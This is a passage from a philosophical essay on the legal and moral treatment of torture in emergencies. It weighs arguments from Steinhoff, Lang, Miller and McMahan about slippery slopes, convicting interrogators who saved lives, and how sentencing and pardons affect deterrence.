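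Steinhoff replies to the fear that torture would spread by arguing that the right to kill in self-defence hasn't led to uncontrolled killing, so anyone who expects a right to defensive torture to lead to uncontrolled torture must think that torture has "some kind of magical or addictive properties". Lang answers that torture needn't be addictive to spread, because its use would depend on who held the right and on their motives and opportunities. Ordinary people rarely need to use their right to self-defence, but the right to torture would in practice belong to people who question suspects every day and whose colleagues will often protect them.

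Lang's answer is convincing, and the effect of using force on police skills makes it stronger. Miller observes that police who rely on beatings tend to be poor at questioning suspects, and that many junior investigators in India have had little or no training in it. As officers lose that skill, they will more often find that questioning has failed and only force is left. A law that permits torture when it is necessary could therefore make it seem necessary more often.

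Nobody has compared similar countries with and without a narrow exception, so it is unclear how much torture one would add. But the burden of proof is on Steinhoff, because his exception would help very few people and the record gives little reason to expect officials to stay within it.

### Punishing someone who acted rightly

Suppose an official tortures the bomber, saves the city and gives herself up. Miller thinks she should lose her job, stand trial and be convicted, but that the authorities should then reduce her sentence to perhaps one day in prison. He considers this a small sacrifice for saving thousands of people. It is hard to imagine a conscientious official who would let the city be destroyed to avoid these penalties.

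A criminal conviction not only punishes the interrogator but also condemns her for doing something she shouldn't have done. If she acted rightly, that condemnation seems false. This objection to convicting her is weaker if the prisoner kept his right not to be tortured and she overrode it as the lesser evil, because she then wronged him and has something to answer for. It is much stronger on McMahan's view that a guilty bomber has forfeited that right, since she has then wronged nobody. Yet McMahan wants harsh punishment for interrogators who torture.

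McMahan could say that the official took the job knowing the rule, and that enforcing it protects many prisoners from officials with worse judgement. This gives her some reason to accept a penalty. But if torturing the bomber was her moral duty, she could have avoided punishment only by acting wrongly, so a long sentence would still be unfair to her. A light sentence would be only slightly unfair, and that is easier to accept than the suffering of innocent people under a law that permitted torture. The father who beats a kidnapper has a stronger claim to mercy, because he never accepted a public office with its rules, and forgiving him does less to encourage the police to torture.

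The law also limits how lenient a sentence can be. A one-day sentence is hard to reconcile with the Convention's requirement that penalties reflect the gravity of torture. In the Gäfgen case, the European Court criticised Germany for punishing its officers too lightly, even though they had only threatened torture.

In 1984 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen distinguished between rules for how people should behave and rules for how courts should judge them. A legal system could forbid interrogators to torture under any circumstances while instructing judges to be lenient toward those who tortured in an emergency. But interrogators can read the judges' decisions. Once they know that courts forgive torture in certain cases, they will treat it as permitted in those cases, and the ban will hardly deter them.

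This is why Gross needs the outcome to be uncertain. Suppose the penalty is ten years in prison and an official thinks she has a 95 per cent chance of a pardon. Her expected sentence is then six months, which is a far stronger deterrent than Miller's single day. A ban does some good even if officials expect to escape punishment, because a junior officer can lawfully refuse an order to torture and a victim has grounds to claim compensation. But it will restrain interrogators only if those who torture on weak evidence, or hide what they did, have good reason to expect prison.
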